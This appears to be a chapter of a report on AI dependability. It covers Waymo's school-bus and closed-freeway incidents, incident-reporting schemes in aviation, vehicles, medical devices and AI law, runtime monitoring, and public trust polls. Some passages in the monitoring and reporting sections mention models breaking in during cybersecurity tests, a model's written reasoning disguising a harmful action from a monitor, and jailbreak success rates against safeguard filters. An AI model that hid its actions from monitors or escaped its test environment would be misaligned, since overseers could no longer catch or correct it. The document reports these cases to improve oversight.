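Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall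 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its software fix was sufficient. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix.

Robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading children, four of them before the Waymo did.

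This case is hard to score because the software stopped and sent the right question to a human, who answered it incorrectly. A fix to the software alone would not have prevented the error. Waymo is still responsible, since it designed the system so that one wrong answer from a person in Michigan could override a stop sign in Texas.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 of Waymo's cars to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the new software. A query is not yet a finding. Waymo replied that its cars have had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Both statements can be true if the later incidents mostly happened between November and March. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because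 the police usually need a witness or a camera on the bus to issue one.

Neither side has published how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, the figure that would settle the dispute. Miles are the wrong measure of exposure here because a car could drive a thousand miles at night without meeting a stopped school bus.

### The closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the early trouble on freeways, which followed a similar course. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding another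 hazard.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. It wrote new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. All the affected cars had the new software four days later.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder.

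California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. The order covers Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem.

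Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere. They had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, three of them outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, CNN, 2026). On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy except to stay off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished that fix on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

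Planners had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that freeways now look like the hardest, which puzzles experts. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but a crew can close a lane overnight with a row of cones, and a car that misreads the cones at 65 miles per hour leaves a worker very little time to move.

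### Working oversight or a misleading average

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) pairs Waymo's claim of far fewer crashes with California's finding of an imminent hazard in its headline. The two are compatible because Waymo counts injuries and crashes on ordinary streets, while the DMV acted on near misses on freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in closed freeway lanes, so they would not have added to its count of serious crashes even if the comparison had included freeways.

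One reading is that oversight worked as it should. The DMV acted before a car hit a construction worker. It withdrew permission for the roads where the evidence was bad and let Waymo keep driving on the streets where the evidence is good. Waymo went further than the order required. Relying on crash counts would have been far too slow. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one in 1,000 killed a worker, there would be a death about every ten years, and until then the crash figures would show no sign of the problem. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which at the same rate of incidents per car would mean a death roughly every two years.

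The other reading is that a good average conceals failures that a competent driver would avoid. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has to respect legal and ethical limits as well as reduce overall risk. Few careful drivers would steer between cones into a lane full of workers, and fewer would do it again after someone had explained the mistake. Waymo has a poor record of correcting such failures. NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had announced a fix, and Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again within five months of its announced fix for construction zones.

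The disagreement depends partly on whether Waymo's fleet is counted as one driver or thousands. An average American drives about 13,500 miles a year, so in the autumn of 2025 the fleet was driving about as much as 7,700 people. A court would probably have taken away the licence of one person who collected 12 citations for passing school buses in under two months, but one citation each for 12 of 7,700 people would have been unremarkable. The five drivers who passed the bus in Austin suggest that many people do so without being caught.

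It makes sense to treat the robotaxi fleet as thousands of drivers when estimating total harm, and by that measure the fleet has done very well. But the cars run much the same software and share its faults, so predicting the next failure is closer to predicting the behavior of a single driver. A failed fix is more worrying than any single violation because the whole fleet returns to the road with the fault.

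Waymo's crash record is therefore a good reason to trust its cars on the streets where the record was measured, but the events of 2026 justify doubting the company when it says it has fixed a fault. Waymo could address that doubt with the failure-free test. If cars with the old software drove past one in every 1,000 stopped school buses they met, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would be enough. Cars that drive millions of miles a week would probably meet that many buses within a school term, and school districts could check the count using the cameras on the buses. Construction zones are rarer and more dangerous to test in, so Waymo would have to stage many of those encounters on a closed track before asking the DMV to let its cars back onto freeways.

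## Can monitoring and incident reports reveal failures in time?

Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case of its school-bus fault about a month after the company released the faulty software. Many failures of AI systems take longer to reach anyone who can correct them, and some never do. Someone has to detect the failure, report it, investigate the cause, change the system and check that the change worked. Delays or loss of information can occur at each step, and people usually keep using the system in the meantime.

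### From failure to correction

In February 2024 a Ford hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 miles per hour and killed the other driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. According to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, Ford learned of the crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum post. It learned of a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but the data did not show whether an airbag had gone off.

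People who notice a failure often don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of several thousand health workers. About 45 per cent had come across a harmful event involving a medical device, but only about 17 per cent had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so these averages are rough.

Reports can also arrive late. American medical device makers have 30 days after learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million such reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71 per cent on time and 9 per cent more than six months after learning of the event. Another 15 per cent had missing or invalid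 dates. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million missed deadlines includes these reports, and without them it falls to about 600,000.

Investigators then need a record of what the system did. In the San Antonio crash, the part of the car that should have recorded BlueCruise's last seconds saved nothing about the collision, and the NTSB could not establish why. A retailer whose refund agent keeps no log would have the same problem.

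Even investigators who find the cause may have no power to order a remedy. NTSB, for example, can only make recommendations. In 2017 it asked NHTSA, the regulator of vehicle safety, to make manufacturers report crashes and the miles their cars drive with automation switched on. NHTSA did not do so, and NTSB (2026) closed the request, recording the response as unacceptable. Its new recommendations to NHTSA cover crash alerts, data recording and driver monitoring, but not mileage reporting.

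The final check is easy to neglect because a fix seems to settle the problem. Incidents can continue after a company announces a fix, as the school-bus case showed.

### Five reports from a hundred failures

Suppose an AI system fails seriously once in every 10,000 uses, and people report 5 per cent of those failures. The number of reports is

reports = uses × failure rate × share reported

A million uses therefore produce 100 serious failures and five reports. On average, the first report comes after 200,000 uses and about 20 failures.

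Reports can reveal a rare failure quickly only if someone collects them from many users. A single retailer with 10,000 requests a month would wait 20 months for its first report. If all the system's customers together make a million requests a month, the first report takes about six days. But if the company that receives it then waits 30 days to tell a regulator, there will be another 100 serious failures during the wait.

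Now suppose the system produces five reports in one quarter and ten in the next. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

| | Uses | Failures per 10,000 uses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 million | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| People use the system twice as much | 2 million | 1 | 5% | 10 |
| People report twice as readily | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| The system fails twice as often | 1 million | 2 | 5% | 10 |
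| The system fails half as often, but use and reporting both double | 2 million | 0.5 | 10% | 10 |

Chance could also explain a jump in reports. If a system averages five reports a quarter, it will get ten or more in about 3 per cent of quarters, so a regulator watching 100 such systems should expect about three false alarms every quarter even if none of them has changed.

To separate these explanations, a regulator needs to know the exposure, which the developer can usually get from its logs. It also needs to estimate the share of failures that people report. One way to estimate this share is to take failures known from another source, such as insurance claims, and count how many also appear in the reports.

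The same arithmetic applies after a fix. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no reports in the next 200,000 uses. It would take about 600,000 uses without a report to be 95 per cent confident that reportable failures had become rarer, and even then people might have stopped reporting them.

TruDi, a device for sinus surgery, shows how hard it is to interpret an increase in incident reports. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI to the device, and at least 100 in about four years afterwards. Some alleged that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were inside a patient's head. TruDi's current owner says no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any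 injury.

An increase that large deserves an investigation. But Reuters gives no count of operations, so the figures do not show whether the device became more dangerous or surgeons used it more often. Lawsuits and publicity may also have prompted more reports.

### Three schemes compared

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but the company had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

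The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, was meant to fill that gap. It collects reports of hazards and near misses from people who work in aviation. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, and the FDA's rules for medical devices instead put legal duties on companies:

| | Aviation's confidential scheme | NHTSA's order | FDA's device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, voluntarily | 106 named companies | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
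| What they report | Unsafe events and hazards | Crashes with automation on in the last 30 seconds | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions |
| Deadline | 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some milder ones | For manufacturers, 30 days, or 5 if the public needs urgent protection |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | The regulator | The regulator |
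| Protection | Confidentiality and, for most honest mistakes, no penalty | Companies can ask to keep three details secret | The FDA withholds trade secrets |

Aviation's scheme is the only one of the three designed mainly to learn from near misses. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and can send an anonymous warning to whoever can fix the problem. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts about 2.07 million reports and 7,436 warnings through 2023. NASA has no power to order changes, but after one warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots might misread in bad weather.

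The number of reports in aviation doesn't measure safety either. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Because it does not write or enforce the safety rules, it has less reason than a regulator to overlook their faults. It can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer, as it did after the Ford crashes.

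NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets stricter deadlines. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report most milder crashes of driverless cars monthly, including any likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

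A short reporting deadline helps only if somebody is ready to act on the report. NHTSA used to require reports of the most serious crashes within one day. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency relaxed this deadline partly because its own follow-up often began several days after a report.

The order has three weaknesses as a source of evidence about reliability. First, it covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report when its cars passed stopped school buses or drove into closed lanes without hitting anything. NHTSA can investigate such events, but it has to learn of them some other way.

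Second, the duty begins only when a company has "notice" of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that a manufacturer can avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, even if its cars can send it. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports on driver-assistance systems, about 85 per cent of the total. Nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's systems may crash more often, but its cars also alert the company to crashes, which is how 83 per cent of its reports began. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes involving other makes.

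Third, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was inside its operating domain. Without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether an update made the cars worse.

### What device reports show about medical AI

The FDA had authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI by late 2025. According to Reuters, the agency received at least 1,401 reports about these devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Most of the others may have had nothing to do with AI.

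*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None included the location of the event, 32 per cent lacked its date, and 73 per cent did not indicate whether a health professional had reported it. Each gap was larger than in reports on medical devices generally. The location and the user matter especially for AI, because a system that works well in one hospital may work badly in another.

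The categories were unreliable too. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death, and in both, the text either said that the device was not to blame or gave no sign that it was. Over 98 per cent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these are bad products, since their manufacturers may report more carefully.

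*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of harmful events for only 5.2 per cent of the AI medical devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The lower rate may mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to recognise.

There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. When an AI system misses a tumour, the scan still looks ordinary, so the failure is harder to notice than a scanner catching fire. Only a comparison with thousands of patient records revealed how often the sepsis model described earlier missed the illness. A doctor who saw one missed case had little reason to blame the model. Babic and colleagues add that the FDA's idea of a "malfunction" fits poorly when a system works well on average but badly for one group of patients,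 or gets worse as the patients change.

Reports of near misses are also scarce. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, in which 16 per cent of the reports described actual harm and only 4 per cent described near misses. It concludes that such reports show that AI can contribute to harm, but not how often it does.

Other countries have similar gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most did not mark which devices used AI. It compares using these databases to driving in severe fog, where a driver can avoid a truck but might not see smaller objects.

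In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace its separate adverse-event databases, with device reports due to join by the end of May. It will publish reports in real time, which should help outsiders spot clusters sooner, but reports can still lack dates and a count of how often a device was used. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch did not change what manufacturers have to report, and it expects more people to misread the data.

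### Reporting rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty. Its *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell a national authority about any "serious incident", which includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident (Jones Walker, 2025). If a business that uses the system cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, it must make the report itself. The authority then has seven days to act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

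Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment described earlier postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the duty covers almost no systems.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

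California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and includes theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is hurt. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

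The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 probably fell outside this definition. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own cases. The public learned of the break-ins because the companies chose to disclose them. California keeps individual reports confidential and does not have to publish its first annual summary until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported.

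New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a slow investigation also delays the deadline.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts could still be valuable, since aviation lacked them in 1974.

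None of these rules requires a developer to publish how much people use its system, so even full compliance would produce a list of incidents without failure rates.

### Databases built from the news

Public databases list thousands of AI failures. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The AI Incident Database's editors review submissions, which mostly link to news reports, while the OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically.

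Journalists choose stories that will interest readers. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine will make the news, but a refund agent that underpays 200 customers by $10 each probably won't. Failures inside companies, or in countries with little press coverage, are also less likely to be reported.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users about tripled, from 100 million to 300 million. ChatGPT is only one product, and many incidents involved other systems, but the comparison shows that the number of incidents can rise quickly even while the rate per user falls.

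The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes both harm and near harm, while the OECD classifies events that could have led to harm separately, as "hazards". Both include cases in which AI worked as its user wanted, such as a fraudster's fake video of a company director. These cases aren't evidence that the system was unreliable.

A news database is still useful for finding out what can go wrong, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. A retailer preparing a safety case could search it for chatbots that invented a refund policy, as Air Canada's did, and test its own agent for the same fault.

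### Monitoring deployed models

A developer need not wait for a customer to complain. It can have software, often another language model, check what its systems do. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of serious failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. In the earlier example, a million uses would give:

| | Serious failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from users | 5 | Unknown |
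| Automatic monitor | 80 | About 1,000 |

The monitor would find its first real failure after about 12,500 uses on average, instead of 200,000. But only about 7 per cent of its flags would be right. If a person took ten minutes to check each flag, checking those from a million uses would take 180 hours. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary uses instead, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms over the same million uses, and the staff might stop reading them carefully.

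Developers have published some error rates, mostly from tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that filters on a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The filters also increased the share of ordinary requests blocked by about 0.4 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test used artificial attempts to get round the safeguards, so it does not show how many real ones the filters miss.

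Live monitoring can perform much worse than its average suggests if the monitor makes the same mistake as the model. For example, Mythos 5's written reasoning made a harmful action look harmless to one of Anthropic's monitors. Monitors can also stop covering what their owners think they cover, as happened when one of Anthropic's safeguards had a gap for eleven months. A company can check for both problems by planting known failures in the traffic and counting how many the monitor flags.

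Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a compromise in which a model summarises conversations, removes personal details and groups similar ones, so that staff see patterns and not individual chats. It also hides very small groups to protect privacy, so it is good for finding common problems but poor for finding a failure that has happened only three times. Some business customers also pay for the developer to keep no record of their use, so there is nothing to search after an incident.

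When monitoring finds a danger, the company must still decide whom to tell. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its monitoring flagged conversations about violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have led to a warning, but OpenAI would also have to send the police the private conversations of many people who would never hurt anyone.

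None of this monitoring works for a developer that has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see how the copies are used or when they fail, and it cannot withdraw them or make their owners install a fix. A business that runs such a model can monitor its own use, and a company that hosts the model can monitor its customers' use, but someone who downloads it to commit fraud will not monitor themselves. Evidence from before release therefore has to count for more with an open-weight model than with one that its developer can monitor and switch off.

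### Does reporting punish the honest?

A common objection to incident reporting is that it punishes whoever is most honest. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its own records and was criticized when it disclosed them, while a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Similarly, a careless reader of NHTSA's figures would conclude that Tesla's driver-assistance systems cause most of the crashes.

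Aviation had this problem at first. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up a reporting scheme and received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports, so NASA took over.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, then destroys the originals. A regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes (NASA, 2016). The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way. But it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the event within ten days if the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

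The promise seems to have worked. The scheme had received a million reports by 2012 without ever revealing who sent one, its director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. The director also credited the reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

Aviation's system of confidential reporting would suit the staff of AI companies better than the companies themselves. An engineer who notices that a monitor has been off for a month, like a pilot who misread an instruction, knows something useful but may fear losing their job. SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but it does not create an independent body to collect near misses and share the lessons. Such a body would also find it harder than NASA does to keep its sources secret, because only a few companies build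 the most capable models, so a detailed account might identify the company and even the team.

Protecting a whole company from penalties would be harder to justify because it would weaken the financial incentive to prevent failures. The company might report a fault instead of paying to fix it. Aviation also limits its protection, excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations.

A fairer remedy is to make all companies look equally hard for failures. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to alert their manufacturer automatically after a serious crash, so that Ford would learn of crashes as reliably as Tesla does. AI developers could likewise be required to monitor an agreed share of use and publish the amount of use alongside the incidents. A developer that found 50 serious incidents in 500 million uses would then report one-fiftieth the incident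 rate of one that found five in a million.

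## Does public trust follow dependability?

Lower failure rates will improve people's opinion of AI only if people notice them. In June 2026 the American pollster Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited, more concerned or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. The concerned share rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since, although AI models have become far more accurate.

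People can be concerned about AI without distrusting it. Someone who expects AI to take their job may be worried because they think it works well. Self-driving cars offer a closer test of whether trust follows dependability. In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA found that 13 per cent of American drivers would trust one to carry them, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Waymo already had a good crash record by then, so trust was moving slowly in the right direction. But AAA's question covered every make of self-driving car, and most of the others had no such record.

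### What the polls ask people to trust

Answers vary greatly with what the question asks people to trust. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults how far they trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on various topics. In the same month the polling company YouGov asked Britons about trusting AI to make decisions or take actions. (The American version of the question, which YouGov put to 1,187 people, specified that this meant going "beyond providing information".)

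In the United States, YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI generally, and YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical or unbiased decisions. Gallup (2026) asked about trust in businesses that use AI. The consultancy EY asked Britons about trust in companies and government agencies, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*.

| What people were asked about | Where and when | Share who trust it | Source |
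|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of chatbots on health, law, elections, climate change and public services | UK, December 2025 | 63–70% | Enock and Margetts |
| AI in general | US, February 2026 | 35% | YouGov |
| AI to make unbiased decisions | US, March–April 2026 | 32% | YouGov |
| AI to make ethical decisions | US, March–April 2026 | 23% | YouGov |
| AI to make decisions or take actions | UK, December 2025 | 18% | YouGov |
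| Companies that use AI in their services | UK, 2026 | 43% | ITPro |
| Businesses to use AI responsibly | US, 2026 | 27% | Gallup |
| Government agencies to manage AI data | UK, 2026 | 41% | ITPro |

The polls used different scales, so small gaps mean little. Enock and Margetts also counted people who trusted chatbots only "somewhat". They recruited participants through a website for research volunteers, and 59 per cent of their sample had a degree. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap of at least 45 points between trusting AI's information and trusting it to act. People can ignore a wrong answer but hear of a wrong action only after it has happened.

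People also accept AI more readily for some tasks than for others. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a report on the same June survey, found that 78 per cent of Americans would accept AI translating for a patient, and a third of those would let it work without human review. Only 5 per cent would let AI decide health insurance claims alone, and 46 per cent wanted it kept out of those decisions entirely. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

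Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling firms do far worse, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five aren't fans. In the United States, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year.

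The largest international study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI, with 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. People were more confident in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society, so a single figure for "trust in AI" combines at least two opinions.

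### Heavy use without much trust

Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. About half of Britons use it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. The British government's science department, DSIT, found that 59 per cent of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, while 74 per cent were concerned that its information might be inaccurate. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped, while use kept rising.

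These totals don't show whether the people who use AI are the same people who distrust it. In YouGov's February poll, 35 per cent of Americans trusted AI and 23 per cent used it regularly, so every regular user could have trusted it. Countries with more trust in AI also tend to use it more. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows India and Nigeria highest on both trust in AI and deliberate use at work, and Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic low on both.

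Within countries, though, many people who worry about AI also use it. In Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*, two-thirds of adults who were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI used it at least occasionally, and a fifth used it daily. EY found that the most frequent users were the most concerned.

Using a tool one doesn't trust much can be rational. Suppose an AI summary saves a worker ten minutes, but one summary in ten contains a mistake that takes half an hour to fix. Fixing mistakes then takes an average of three minutes per summary, so the worker still saves seven. If each mistake took three hours to fix, the average would be 18 minutes, and the worker would lose eight minutes per summary by using the tool. Someone who thinks AI is often inaccurate can therefore still use it all day for work where mistakes are quick to fix.

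Much AI use seems to be of this kind. One in three workers in Britain uses AI on the job, "although not to do very much" (YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*). Their tasks include brainstorming (48 per cent) and transcribing or summarising meetings (44 per cent). Across 32 countries, 62 per cent of workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time in the past year (Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*).

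Workplace pressure explains some of the rest. In the Melbourne study, half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. But it can't account for personal use, which is more common. Of the generative AI users in DSIT's online sample, 83 per cent had used it in their personal lives and 54 per cent for work.

The explanation that sceptical users check AI output is poorly supported. Two-thirds of the employees who used AI in the Melbourne study said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. According to Laughlin, most consumers trust themselves to use AI.

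### Following wrong advice

Experiments give reason to doubt that confidence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

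In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them how they were doing. This helped, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

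People might be more careful when more depends on the answer, so studies of professionals matter more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 85 per cent.

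Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent. A hospital that relied on junior staff to catch the software's errors would catch few of them.

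People can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, barely above the 74 per cent of those who couldn't, although GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent. More trust in AI would have helped these doctors but harmed those in Pakistan, so both groups lacked a way to tell good advice from bad.

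### Wording, explanations and accuracy figures

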